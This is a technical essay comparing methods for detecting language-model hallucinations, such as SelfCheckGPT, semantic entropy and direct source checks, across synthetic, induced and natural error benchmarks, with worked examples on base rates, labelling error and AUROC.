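Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, tested two detectors on synthetic and natural errors in answers to the same problems. In each problem, a language model turns a description of a business decision into mathematical formulas and computer code. A typical error is to replace the description's "exactly two" with "at most two". Li and colleagues made 1,266 synthetic cases by inserting one error at a time into 484 correct solutions. For the natural errors, they had 13 models solve the same 484 problems, and experts labelled the errors in all 6,292 results.

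One detector uses a single prompt for all its checks, while another, OptArgus, divides them among several specialised prompts. On synthetic errors, the first problem OptArgus reported was in the right broad category 76.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the single prompt. On natural outputs, OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.617 for finding outputs with any error, compared with 0.521 for the single prompt.

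OptArgus did better on both sets, but with only two detectors, the ranking would match across the sets half the time by chance. We also can't compare the size of the improvement between the sets, because Li and colleagues used different measures for each.

A realistic mix of errors would be hard to guess. Li and colleagues list 18 types of error in the objective (what the solution should maximise or minimise) and 18 in the variables (what it can change), but in the natural outputs they counted 92 cases with an objective error and 1,126 with a variable error. A synthetic set that gave every type equal weight would contain as many objective errors as variable errors. It might still show which of these two detectors is better, since OptArgus had the higher F1 score in every broad category of natural error, but it would give a poor estimate of how many errors each would find.

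### What synthetic errors can do when natural ones are scarce

The datasets in *On A Scale From 1 to 5* came from travel products and contained only correct outputs, so the researchers had GPT-4o edit them. In one version of a summary, it changed the price of a booking. In another, it kept the price and added that this was roughly the cost of a new iPhone.

Editing let the researchers control the number of false sentences in each summary, which they couldn't do with natural errors. They took 51 five-sentence summaries and replaced one sentence, then two, and so on up to five, to check whether a detector's score got steadily worse as the share of false sentences rose. This is a sensible test of how a scoring scale behaves. But a summariser is unlikely to mention an iPhone unprompted, and the test data contained no natural errors, so we can't tell from the results how well the detectors would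 find them.

Researchers who use synthetic errors can at least check whether a detector is only recognising the edits. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a detector to find errors in translations from Sinhala into English. They had made every error by editing the English, so the detector might have learned to recognise the edits without using the Sinhala. When they shuffled or removed the Sinhala sentences, the AUROC fell from 0.970 to chance, so the detector was relying on the Sinhala.

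This control doesn't show whether the errors are realistic or the labels are correct. In part of the data, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's software can label a harmless synonym as an error, for example "stated" where the reference translation has "said". They expect this to cause false alarms in use.

Lin and colleagues instead tested their detector on reviews that two other language models had altered. Its F1 score for detection changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detector didn't depend on patterns specific to the model that made its training data. It could still have learned to recognise something common to all sentences rewritten by language models. Researchers could test for this by having a model rewrite true sentences without changing their meaning and counting how many the detector flags.

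### A test with all three kinds of error

None of these studies ran the same detectors on natural, induced and synthetic errors from one model. That comparison would show directly whether induced and synthetic errors are good substitutes for natural ones. Researchers could have a model answer questions with source passages and have people check the answers. If 4% are wrong, 7,500 answers will yield 300 natural errors. They could then ask the same questions without the passages to induce errors, and edit some of the model's correct answers to make synthetic ones.

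The correct answers in each set matter as much as the errors. If only the errors come from prompts without a passage, a detector can score well by recognising that the passage is missing. The induced set therefore needs correct answers from the same prompts. The synthetic set needs correct answers that someone has reworded without changing the meaning, so that a detector can't identify the errors just by recognising edited text.

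Every detector, including SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, a rewording method and a hidden-state probe, should then run on all three sets. With 300 errors and 300 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a difference of 0.05 between detectors would usually be visible. Researchers should report the two measures of overlap for the induced errors, the share of each error type in each set, and the ranking of the detectors.

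Some differences between the detector rankings will be due to chance. Researchers could estimate how many by splitting the natural errors into two random halves and comparing the rankings from each half. If the rankings from induced and natural errors agree about as well as those from the two halves, the induced errors are good enough for choosing a detector, even if the types of error differ. If the rankings agree only after matching the types, as they nearly did for hallucinations in *HalOmi*, researchers could weight each type of induced error by how often it occurs naturally. They would still need a sample of natural errors to measure those frequencies.

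## Does agreement between samples show faithfulness to a source?

When a model summarises a text or answers a question from retrieved documents, a reader can check its output against the source. Sampling methods instead compare the model's outputs with each other, so the source affects the result only by influencing what the model writes.

### Stable or unstable, supported or unsupported

Suppose a model summarises this invented notice: "The Eiffel Tower in Paris closed on Monday because its staff are on strike. The operator expects to reopen it on Thursday. Ticket holders can claim a refund online." We use the prompting version of SelfCheckGPT to check four sentences from the summary against ten more summaries.

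| Sentence | Further summaries that support it | Supported by the notice | SelfCheckGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower should reopen on Thursday. | 10 | yes | 0 |
| Ticket holders can claim a refund online. | 3 | yes | 0.7 |
| The staff are striking over pay. | 10 | no | 0 |
| The closure affects 60,000 visitors. | 1 | no | 0.9 |

The model adds "over pay" every time, perhaps because strikes are often about pay. It mentions refunds in only three summaries and leaves them out of the others to save space. No threshold classifies all four sentences correctly, because the unsupported claim about pay has a lower score than the supported one about refunds.

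Semantic entropy has the same problem. If we ask for a one-sentence summary ten times, the model might write about the reopening four times, the closure three times and refunds three times. The entropy is 1.09 nats, although all ten summaries are faithful. If it wrote all ten times that the staff were striking over pay, which the source doesn't say, the entropy would be 0. This is like a self-consistent error, except that the claim may be true.

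In a real example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a model had to explain how to prepare for an ultrasound, using passages that recommended 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for 3D scans and 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Both ranges are in the prompt for every sample, so a model that confuses them once may well do so again.

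### Removing or changing the source

Another approach is to perturb the source and see whether the answer follows. We can remove the notice and ask the same question again, or change Thursday to Friday and check whether the model now answers Friday. If we can see token probabilities, we can measure the effect of removing the source:

D = log P(answer | question, source) − log P(answer | question).

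A positive D means that the source makes the answer more likely. These are invented probabilities for four answers about the notice.

| Question | Answer | With source | Without source | D | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will the tower reopen? | Thursday | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.79 | yes |
| Where is the tower? | Paris | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | yes |
| From which day can people claim refunds? | Monday | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 | no |
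| Why are the staff on strike? | pay | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 | no |

The low D for "pay" correctly suggests that the answer comes from the model's own assumptions. But "Monday" has the same D as "Thursday", even though the notice doesn't say when refunds start. The model took a day that the notice gives for something else. "Paris" has a D near 0 because the model could locate the tower without the notice, even though the notice supports that answer.

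D therefore measures how much an answer depends on the source, not whether the source supports it. Changing a fact in the source has the same limitation. If we change Monday to Tuesday, the model may move the refund date to Tuesday, which is still unsupported. If we change Paris to Lyon, the model may still answer Paris, but that doesn't make its original answer unfaithful. For "pay", there is no fact in the notice to change.

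Removing the source can also mislead an automatic faithfulness score. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems that answered from retrieved passages, and 0.978 for a system that had no passages. The metric checked for claims that contradicted the passages, so the system without passages had nothing to contradict. Researchers who remove a source should still check whether the original text supports the answers, rather than whether it contradicts them.

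### What counts as an error in each test set

RAGTruth contains natural errors. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six models, which answered questions from web passages, summarised news or described restaurants and bars from structured records and reviews. Two annotators marked the errors in each of the 17,790 responses, and a third reviewed cases where their marks differed considerably. They found errors in 43.1% of all responses, including 13.7% of GPT-4's and 65.9% of Mistral-7B's.

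The annotators distinguished conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and labelled each as evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts. Additions counted as errors even if they were probably true, but the annotators marked those as "implicit truth" so that other researchers could treat them differently. They also separately marked errors that arose when some models read empty fields in the business records as "no", a mistake that a model may repeat in every sample.

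The labels in FaithBench (2025), a set of summaries by recent models, depend more on whether a reader would mind the error. According to Belikova and Rykov, its annotators could label a hallucination questionable, benign or unwanted. Unwanted hallucinations either contradict the source or add a claim that is both unsupported and false.

This difference affects a sampling method's score. If the notice about the strike hadn't mentioned Paris, a model might still have added it to every summary. Under RAGTruth's labels, this would be an error that sampling missed. Under FaithBench's, it would probably be benign, so sampling would be correct not to flag it.

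RAGTruth's original labels also seem to have missed many errors. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth responses raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. For the full test portion, they reviewed only the responses where a language model's judgment differed from the original label, about 58% of the total, and left the other labels unchanged. The revised labels contain 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination. Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard, but a detector tested on the original labels could be marked wrong for finding real errors.

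For FaithEval, by contrast, Ming and colleagues wrote source contexts that lack the answer, contradict themselves or contradict common knowledge, and then tested whether models' answers were faithful to them. Belikova and Rykov classify the dataset as synthetic, but the models themselves make the errors, under conditions chosen to provoke them, so I would call the errors induced.

HaluEval's question-answering part pairs each passage and question with a right answer and a hallucinated one (*CHORD*, 2026). The hallucinated samples are synthetic, since researchers instructed ChatGPT to write them and then selected difficult ones (*HaluEval*, 2023). A separate part has human labels on ChatGPT's ordinary replies. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may fail to follow an instruction to hallucinate, and that the supposedly right answers may contain errors, so some of the labels in a synthetic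 set may be wrong.

### Sampling compared with a direct check

Niu and colleagues compared SelfCheckGPT with prompting a model to find hallucinations in a response, given the source. For SelfCheckGPT, they drew three more responses from the model that wrote the original and used GPT-3.5 to compare the responses. This gave an F1 score of 0.588, higher than the 0.529 from using GPT-3.5 to check the response directly against the source.

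SelfCheckGPT beat a direct check by GPT-3.5 mostly because GPT-3.5 was a poor checker. On question answering, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.437 and the direct check scored 0.308. Flagging every answer would score about 0.31, because Chen and colleagues' results on the same part of RAGTruth imply that about 18% of the test answers contain an error. With a better checker, direct checking did better than SelfCheckGPT. Over all three tasks, a direct check by GPT-4-turbo scored 0.634, and a Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training data scored 0.787.

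Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four sets of questions with source passages. The table shows the F1 scores. I calculated the third column from the share of answers with an error.

| Test set | Answers with an error | Flagging everything | SelfCheckGPT | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (synthetic) | 50% | 0.67 | 0.869 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth, questions | 18% | 0.31 | 0.346 | 0.617 |
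| Dolly | 45% | 0.62 | 0.667 | 0.651 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.675 | 0.694 |

The direct check was far better than SelfCheckGPT on RAGTruth, but the two methods were close on the other natural sets, Dolly and TRIVIA+. Dolly is too small for a difference of 0.016 to mean much. SelfCheckGPT also had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised its F1 score, while the direct check answered only yes or no.

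SelfCheckGPT had its largest lead over the direct check on HaluEval, the only synthetic set, probably because further samples tend to contradict synthetic errors.

SelfCheckGPT's score on the RAGTruth questions was 0.437 in Niu and colleagues' test but 0.346 in Chen and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues seem to have drawn their samples from newer models than the ones that wrote the answers. If so, the samples couldn't show how much the original models' answers varied. The two tests also used different versions of SelfCheckGPT, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the samples.

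On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' own set, sampling did worse than the direct check on long documents, even though these are also harder to check directly. With sources under 1,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.739 and the direct check 0.712. With sources over 5,000 characters, they scored 0.508 and 0.621. A long document probably gives the model more supported things to say, so its faithful answers may vary more too.

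Yu and colleagues found a much larger gap on the 408 relabelled responses from RAGTruth. SelfCheckGPT with ten samples had an F1 score of 0.244, while a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini to check the response against the source scored 0.727. Their method scored 0.776. It splits a response into claims and checks each one first against overlapping parts of the source, then against the whole source.

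The threshold explains much of SelfCheckGPT's low score. Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, at which 84% of its flags were right but it found only 14% of the responses with errors. It would have found more at a lower threshold. Yu and colleagues ran the comparison to test their own method, so the finding that SelfCheckGPT scored lower is more reliable than the size of the gap.

Better models usually improve the direct check. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various models judge single claims against source documents. On the claims from RAGTruth, GPT-4o scored 81.8 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 scored 89.1. However, o3 scored 80.6, so a newer or more expensive model isn't always better. These scores aren't comparable with the F1 scores above, which are for whole responses.

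### Similarity to a source is not support

Some detectors measure how similar the answer is to the source. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a score that combines embedding similarity, the similarity of individual words and the output of an entailment classifier. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then measured the share of faithful responses that the detector wrongly flagged.

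| Test set | Source of the false answers | Hallucinations caught | Faithful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on instruction | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | six models, natural errors | 94.5% | 87.7% |

On HaluEval, the detector was worse than random, flagging 94.5% of the hallucinations and all of the faithful responses. A random detector would flag both at about the same rate. When Sinha lowered the target to 80%, the detector caught 80.6% of the hallucinations and flagged 90.2% of the faithful responses. This may be because some hallucinated answers repeat much of the passage's wording and so look more similar to it than a short correct answer does.

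Sinha concludes that similarity works on synthetic hallucinations but fails on real ones, and counts HaluEval's errors as real because ChatGPT wrote them. Belikova and Rykov classify them as synthetic because ChatGPT was instructed to write them, which I think is more accurate. The first two rows therefore compare crude synthetic errors with subtle ones. The RAGTruth row is the evidence about natural errors, and it supports Sinha's warning, although the 87.7% comes from only 65 faithful responses (95% confidence interval 77% to 95%).

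HaluEval is easy for some detectors. A classifier that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on HaluEval had an F1 score of 0.996, while classifiers they fine-tuned the same way on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ scored 0.671 and 0.663. A classifier that has been trained on many examples of how ChatGPT writes these errors can easily detect them, even when a similarity score barely does.

Sinha's broader claim that entailment classifiers fail is too strong. Two such classifiers combined flagged 57% of HaluEval's faithful responses while catching 93% of the hallucinations, which is still poor but much better than flagging 100%. GPT-4o mini, asked directly whether the response was faithful to the document, flagged 7% of the faithful responses but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the embedding score would flag about 78% of faithful responses if it caught the same share.

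He also reports that a SelfCheckGPT-style baseline had a false positive rate of 100% on HaluEval. But he says only that the baseline uses an entailment classifier to score consistency, and doesn't mention drawing further samples. I wouldn't treat this result as evidence against sampling, especially since Chen and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT did well on HaluEval.

### Faithful answers with unfaithful reasoning

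Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Semantic entropy compares only the final answers, so a model can make an unsupported claim in its reasoning without affecting the score.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when small models answer questions about news articles in the prompt. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each sentence of the reasoning was faithful to the article. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each part was entirely faithful.

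| Model | Final answer | All the reasoning | Key steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0 | 28.4 | 52.9 |

Qwen3-1.7B combined a faithful answer with unfaithful reasoning in at least 63.6% of cases, and the DeepSeek model did so in at least 61.4%. The shares would be this low only if each model's answer was faithful every time its reasoning was.

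These figures partly reflect the length of the reasoning, since one unfaithful sentence fails the whole text. If each sentence had a 95% chance of being faithful, independently of the others, only 28% of 25-sentence texts would pass. Some failures may also be harmless remarks that don't affect the answer. The figures for key steps are therefore more informative, because they cover only the sentences most relevant to the answer. Even by that measure, Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning failed in almost half the cases.

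Nie and colleagues also showed that false steps can lead to unfaithful answers to other questions. They took cases in which the answer was correct but the reasoning was unfaithful. For each case, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions based on the false steps, and kept the one that caused the most errors. The two models gave unfaithful answers to 59% and 49% of the selected questions. The rates would be lower for typical questions of this kind.

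Both models are very small, so these rates probably don't apply to larger ones. But with a model of any size, ten samples can agree on the right answer even if all ten contain unsupported reasoning, so anyone who relies on the reasoning has to check it against the source too.

### When sampling adds something to a direct check

If the source is available and a capable model can read it, checking the response directly against the source is usually the better first step. This tests faithfulness directly and can take a single call, whereas sampling needs several more responses. Adding sampling is useful only if it finds errors that the direct check misses.

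Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported and a direct check finds 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 60 supported answers, so it passes 860 answers, of which 20 are unsupported. If sampling then flags 30% of those 20 errors and 10% of the 840 supported answers, it finds six more errors and raises 84 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error is. The overall F1 scores in the studies above don't show how well sampling works on answers that a direct check has passed.

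Sampling can help when the source contradicts itself. If one retrieved passage gives Thursday as the reopening date and another gives Friday, a check that only looks for support may pass either answer. Several samples may include both dates, so the user can see the conflict. Yu and colleagues' method could also catch the conflict without sampling, because it checks for contradictions as well as support.

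Once a direct check has found an unsupported addition, sampling may help show whether it is true. If every summary adds that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the model probably learned this in training, while a visitor count that changes between summaries may be invented. This could help an editor decide what to verify first, though "over pay" would still look reliable. Researchers could test this on RAGTruth by checking whether additions marked "implicit truth" vary less than others.

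Additional responses also give a direct check more to choose from. Niu and colleagues took one response from Llama-2-7B and one from Mistral-7B for each of 450 inputs, and kept the one in which their fine-tuned detector found fewer errors. This lowered the share of responses with a hallucination to 41.1%, compared with 52.4% for a random choice. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share fell from 9.8% to 5.6%. The responses came from two different models, so several samples from one model might offer less choice, especially if they all repeat the same unsupported detail.

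When Niu and colleagues accepted only responses in which the detector found no errors, the rate for the two smaller models fell to 19.3%. But 122 of the 450 inputs then had no acceptable response, so part of that improvement came from leaving difficult inputs unanswered.

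## Do detection scores hold up in independent tests?

Most published scores for sampling methods come from the method's inventors or from people proposing a rival. Inventors can pick questions and settings that suit their method, and people proposing a rival have little reason to tune the older methods they compare it with. Sampling methods have generally scored lower in later tests, though often as much because of the tests as the methods.

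### Seventeen datasets and the same five samples

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, summaries, maths, computer code and calls to software tools. The main tests used four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The errors are natural because the models made them while doing the tasks, although some datasets, such as TruthfulQA, favour questions that tend to cause mistakes.

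Each model wrote a main answer and five more at temperature 1, and every sampling method used the same five. GPT-4o-mini labelled the main answers by comparing them with reference answers. Li and colleagues left out abstentions.

With Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.588 across all the datasets and ranked 15th of 17 entries, which included two versions of SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT's entailment version ranked eighth, with 0.625. With Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy scored 0.621 and the entailment version scored 0.679. Farquhar and colleagues' own average for semantic entropy was 0.790. Manakul and colleagues reported AUC-PR for SelfCheckGPT, so we can't compare their numbers directly with these AUROC scores.

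The next table gives the average AUROC on the eight question-answering datasets.

| Method | Extra samples | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Word overlap between samples | 5 | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 5 | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
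| Self-evaluation | 0 | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA, a hidden-state probe | 0 | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity, which rises as the average probability of an answer's tokens falls, needs only the main answer, yet it beat all three sampling methods in the table with every model. With the Qwen models, asking the model whether its answer was correct (self-evaluation) also did much better than sampling. SAPLMA had the highest scores, but Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from the same datasets, which gave it an advantage.

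The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.791 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.715 with Qwen3-8B, so the original result roughly holds for trivia. SelfCheckGPT's entailment version scored higher, at 0.845 and 0.836. On SVAMP, a set of maths problems that Farquhar and colleagues also used, semantic entropy scored only 0.530 and 0.618.

Semantic entropy also did poorly on SQuAD, scoring 0.637 and 0.575. Li and colleagues gave the models the passages that contain the answers, whereas Farquhar and colleagues withheld them. Tong and colleagues likewise found that semantic entropy did much worse on SQuAD with the passages than without them.

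Scores for single datasets can be very rough. All 17 scores for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA are multiples of 1/128, as we would expect if the test compared only 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. Sixteen answers of one kind and four of the other would make 64 pairs.

### What happens when easy and hard questions are mixed

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and the multiple-choice science set ARC-Challenge. Software labelled the 600 responses by matching them to reference answers. The sampling methods used five answers at temperature 0.7.

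Over all 600 responses, self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688. A measure of agreement among samples had 0.638, and semantic entropy came fourth of six, with 0.527. Cherif describes self-evaluation as asking the model to rate its own claims, but elsewhere attributes its results to embedding similarity, so it isn't clear what produced the top score.

The AUROC of 0.527 overstates how well semantic entropy detected errors. Semantic entropy was slightly higher for correct responses than for errors, so Cherif reversed the score after seeing the labels. Without the reversal, the AUROC would be 0.473. Someone with no labelled answers wouldn't know to reverse it.

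Cherif attributes the reversal to small models repeating the same misconceptions when they are wrong and phrasing correct answers in more varied ways. But on TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions, the reversed score had an AUROC of only 0.45, so the original direction would have given about 0.55. The reversal helped most on ARC-Challenge, where the models made just five errors in total.

Mixing the three sets probably explains some of the result. The models were wrong on 93% of TruthfulQA, 74% of Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge. AUROC compares every error with every correct response, and about 87% of those pairs combine responses from two different sets. The overall AUROC therefore depends mostly on how scores differ between sets, and much less on whether a detector can find the errors within a set.

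*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on answers from one model, Mistral-7B, to a mix of seven question sets with error rates from 27% to 85%. It reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy, 0.579 for stand-ins for SelfCheckGPT, and 0.812 for its own method, also called BEACON. BEACON's classifier, which combines 31 measurements from about 30 generations per question, was trained on labelled answers, while the older methods were not.

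When Bera and colleagues trained and tested BEACON on one question set at a time, it scored between 0.541 and 0.751, below its overall score in every case. Smaller training sets may explain part of the gap. But a classifier can also do well on the mixture by recognizing which set a question comes from and giving higher scores to questions from sets with more errors. Bera and colleagues rescaled the measurements within each set, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

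BEACON also reports an AUROC of 0.281 for the entropy of answers grouped by embedding, which is harder to explain. Reversing the score would have raised this to 0.719, well above every other baseline. By this measure, more varied answers were more likely to count as correct, the opposite of what sampling methods assume. The sizes given for the seven sets also add up to 6,017 examples, not the stated total of 7,617. These problems make BEACON weak evidence against the older methods, even setting aside its authors' interest in a rival method.

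In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues may also have reversed the scores of detectors whose AUROC fell below 0.50. Many AUROCs in the main table are barely above 0.50 and none are below it, although some weak detectors should have fallen below it by chance.

### Detectors in five languages

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered short questions about capitals, countries and official languages. They also answered multiple-choice exam questions in every language except Urdu.

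The models' average accuracy on the questions about capitals fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a hidden-state probe fell much less, from 0.79 to about 0.70. The probes did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every language.

For the sampling methods, Datta and colleagues compare the change in accuracy with the change in AUROC as a ratio. These ratios imply that the AUROC for capitals changed by about 0.12 between English and Urdu for semantic entropy and about 0.07 for SelfCheckGPT, but they don't show whether it rose or fell. A small change doesn't necessarily mean a detector is robust, because an AUROC that starts near 0.5 has little room to fall.

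The probes' advantage depends on having labelled answers in the language being tested. When Datta and colleagues trained a probe on English and tested it on the Urdu questions about capitals, its AUROC was close to chance, about a third lower than in English. Someone with no labelled Urdu answers might therefore do better with sampling, which needs no training.

### Different methods under the same name

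These tests didn't always use the same version of a method as its inventors. Datta and colleagues used SelfCheckGPT's n-gram version, which performed worse than the entailment and prompting versions in Manakul and colleagues' tests. For semantic entropy, Datta and colleagues grouped answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment.

Li and colleagues used entailment but replaced the usual classifier because it wouldn't run on their system. Farquhar and colleagues gave the classifier the question along with each answer, but Li and colleagues don't mention doing this. Without the question, the classifier may fail to match a short answer with a full sentence that means the same thing.

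They also appear to weight each answer by its total probability, without Farquhar and colleagues' correction for length. Suppose two 200-token solutions to a maths problem reach different answers, with average log-probabilities per token of −0.30 and −0.32. With the correction, they have almost equal weight and the entropy is 0.69. Without it, their total log-probabilities are −60 and −64, so the more likely solution gets 98% of the weight and the entropy is 0.09. This may be one reason semantic entropy was close to chance on maths with both Llama models.

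There is other evidence that the grouping step worked badly. Grouping answers by meaning improved detection in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, but in *OpenHalDet*, an entropy measure without grouping scored 0.661 and 0.697 on question answering with the two Llama models, beating semantic entropy on both. The low scores for semantic entropy are therefore weaker evidence about the original method than they seem.

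The number of samples and the temperature also affect the scores, because semantic entropy is 0 whenever all the samples agree. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one answer 80% of the time and a single other answer 20% of the time. Ten samples, the number Farquhar and colleagues drew, would all agree 11% of the time. Five samples at temperature 1, as in *OpenHalDet*, would all agree 33% of the time, and five at 0.7, as in *HalluScan*, would all agree 52% of the time.

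### Labels and the length of answers

A detector's score also depends on how wrong answers are identified. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. When they checked 750 responses by hand, this rule was right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% of the time in the other languages.

Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share b of those labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, then

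measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

If a detector's true AUROC is 0.80, its measured AUROC is 0.77 when 5% of the labels in each class are wrong and 0.73 when 12% are wrong. Worse labels alone could therefore make a detector look worse in Urdu than in English.

Labelling mistakes can also make a detector look better if they follow the same pattern as its score. Many researchers label answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words aren't in the reference. With a cut-off of 0.5, this correct sentence counts as a hallucination. A detector that gives longer answers higher scores will then seem to find hallucinations, even if it only measures length.

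*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports how several detectors' scores changed when a language model instead of ROUGE judged the answers. With a Llama model, semantic entropy's average AUC-PR over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA was 0.731 with ROUGE labels and 0.729 with the judge's labels. Switching to the judge's labels raised the score from 0.842 to 0.879 on SQuAD but lowered it from 0.536 to 0.506 on TriviaQA.

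The new labels also changed the ranking. Semantic entropy fell from joint fourth of seven detectors to last, though the differences were small. Some of the changes may be due to the base rate rather than the detectors, because AUC-PR depends on the base rate and new labels can change it.

The same comparison included a detector that used only answer length. It scored 0.737 with ROUGE labels and 0.754 with the judge's labels, beating semantic entropy both times without extra samples. ROUGE alone can't explain its advantage, which grew with the judge's labels. Either the wrong answers really were longer, or the judge was also biased against long answers.

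Length may affect sampling methods too, because a longer answer has more details that can vary between samples. Researchers can check for this by comparing errors only with correct answers of similar length. If a sampling method still distinguishes the two, its scores reflect more than length.

### How the base rate changes the value of an alarm

Even an accurate AUROC doesn't show how often a detector's flags are right, because that also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong statements and 20% of correct ones. About 73% of the sentences contained an error in the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues used to test SelfCheckGPT. The table shows this detector's expected results for 1,000 statements if 73% contain errors and if 5% do.

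| Share of statements that are wrong | Wrong statements flagged | Correct statements flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 584 of 730 | 54 of 270 | 92% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% |

The AUROC is 0.80 in both rows because it doesn't depend on the base rate. But at a base rate of 5%, most alarms are false because correct statements far outnumber incorrect ones.

If p is the base rate, r the share of errors that the detector flags and f the share of correct statements that it flags, then

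share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

If 5% of statements are wrong and the detector still catches 80% of them, half its alarms will be right only if it flags about 4% of correct statements instead of 20%.

Cherif chose thresholds that maximised F1 on TruthfulQA, then applied them to two other question sets. The detectors' average F1 scores were 0.85 on TruthfulQA, 0.82 on Natural Questions and only 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every response, regardless of its content, would have scored about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05, so the two high scores are not evidence of good detection.

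### Current models and closed interfaces

The models in these tests are all open and have at most 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues ran selected experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, and Datta and colleagues also used a Llama model of that size. The largest model Cherif tested has 3 billion parameters, and Bera and colleagues used only Mistral-7B. *The Illusion of Progress* covers Llama and Mistral models. No frontier model released in 2026 was included, so these tests don't measure how well sampling detects such models' errors.

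Companies can also limit what users can test. If an interface fixes the temperature at 0, resampling reveals almost nothing, so the user has to change the prompt instead. If it fixes the temperature at 1, sampling works as usual. If the company doesn't disclose the temperature, users can't rely on a published threshold and have to set their own using answers they have checked.

Hidden reasoning makes token probabilities less reliable for detection, and it affects sampling less. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and the model then writes the chosen answer with 99% probability. A user who sees only the final answer's probability will think the model is almost certain. Resampling can still reveal the disagreement if the model reasons afresh each time, but each sample then needs extra compute for the reasoning, and the user can't see where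 two samples diverged.

Most of the best detectors in *OpenHalDet* need the model's activations, which such an interface doesn't provide. Users could still ask the model to evaluate its own answer, a method that did well in both *OpenHalDet* and *HalluScan*. Any new test on commercial models should therefore compare sampling with self-evaluation.

### A comparison that would settle the dispute

A fair comparison would use ordinary users' questions and current models' answers, without withholding passages or selecting hard cases. Researchers should keep the natural base rate of hallucinations and report results separately for each kind of task. Before the test, they should also use a separate set of answers to fix the direction of every score and any threshold.

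Every detector should be allowed the same number of generated tokens per answer, including those used to write new questions and compare answers. A method that rewords the question would then have to draw fewer answers than one that only resamples. The baselines should include length and self-evaluation. The inventors of each method should be able to check the code for it, so that nobody can blame a low score on a replaced classifier or a missing correction.

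Annotators should label the answers using reliable sources, without seeing the detectors' scores. They could label only some of the answers. Suppose we run five detectors on 10,000 answers, and each flags the 300 it scores as most suspicious. Annotators would check all the flagged answers, at most 1,500, and a random 1,000 of the rest. We could then count how many flags were correct and use the random sample to estimate how many errors all five detectors missed.

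If 5% of the answers are wrong, 300 answers chosen at random would contain about 15 errors. Suppose the 300 answers selected by resampling contained 150. The extra samples would hardly be worth generating if the 300 selected by self-evaluation contained 145 errors, but they probably would be if those contained only 80.
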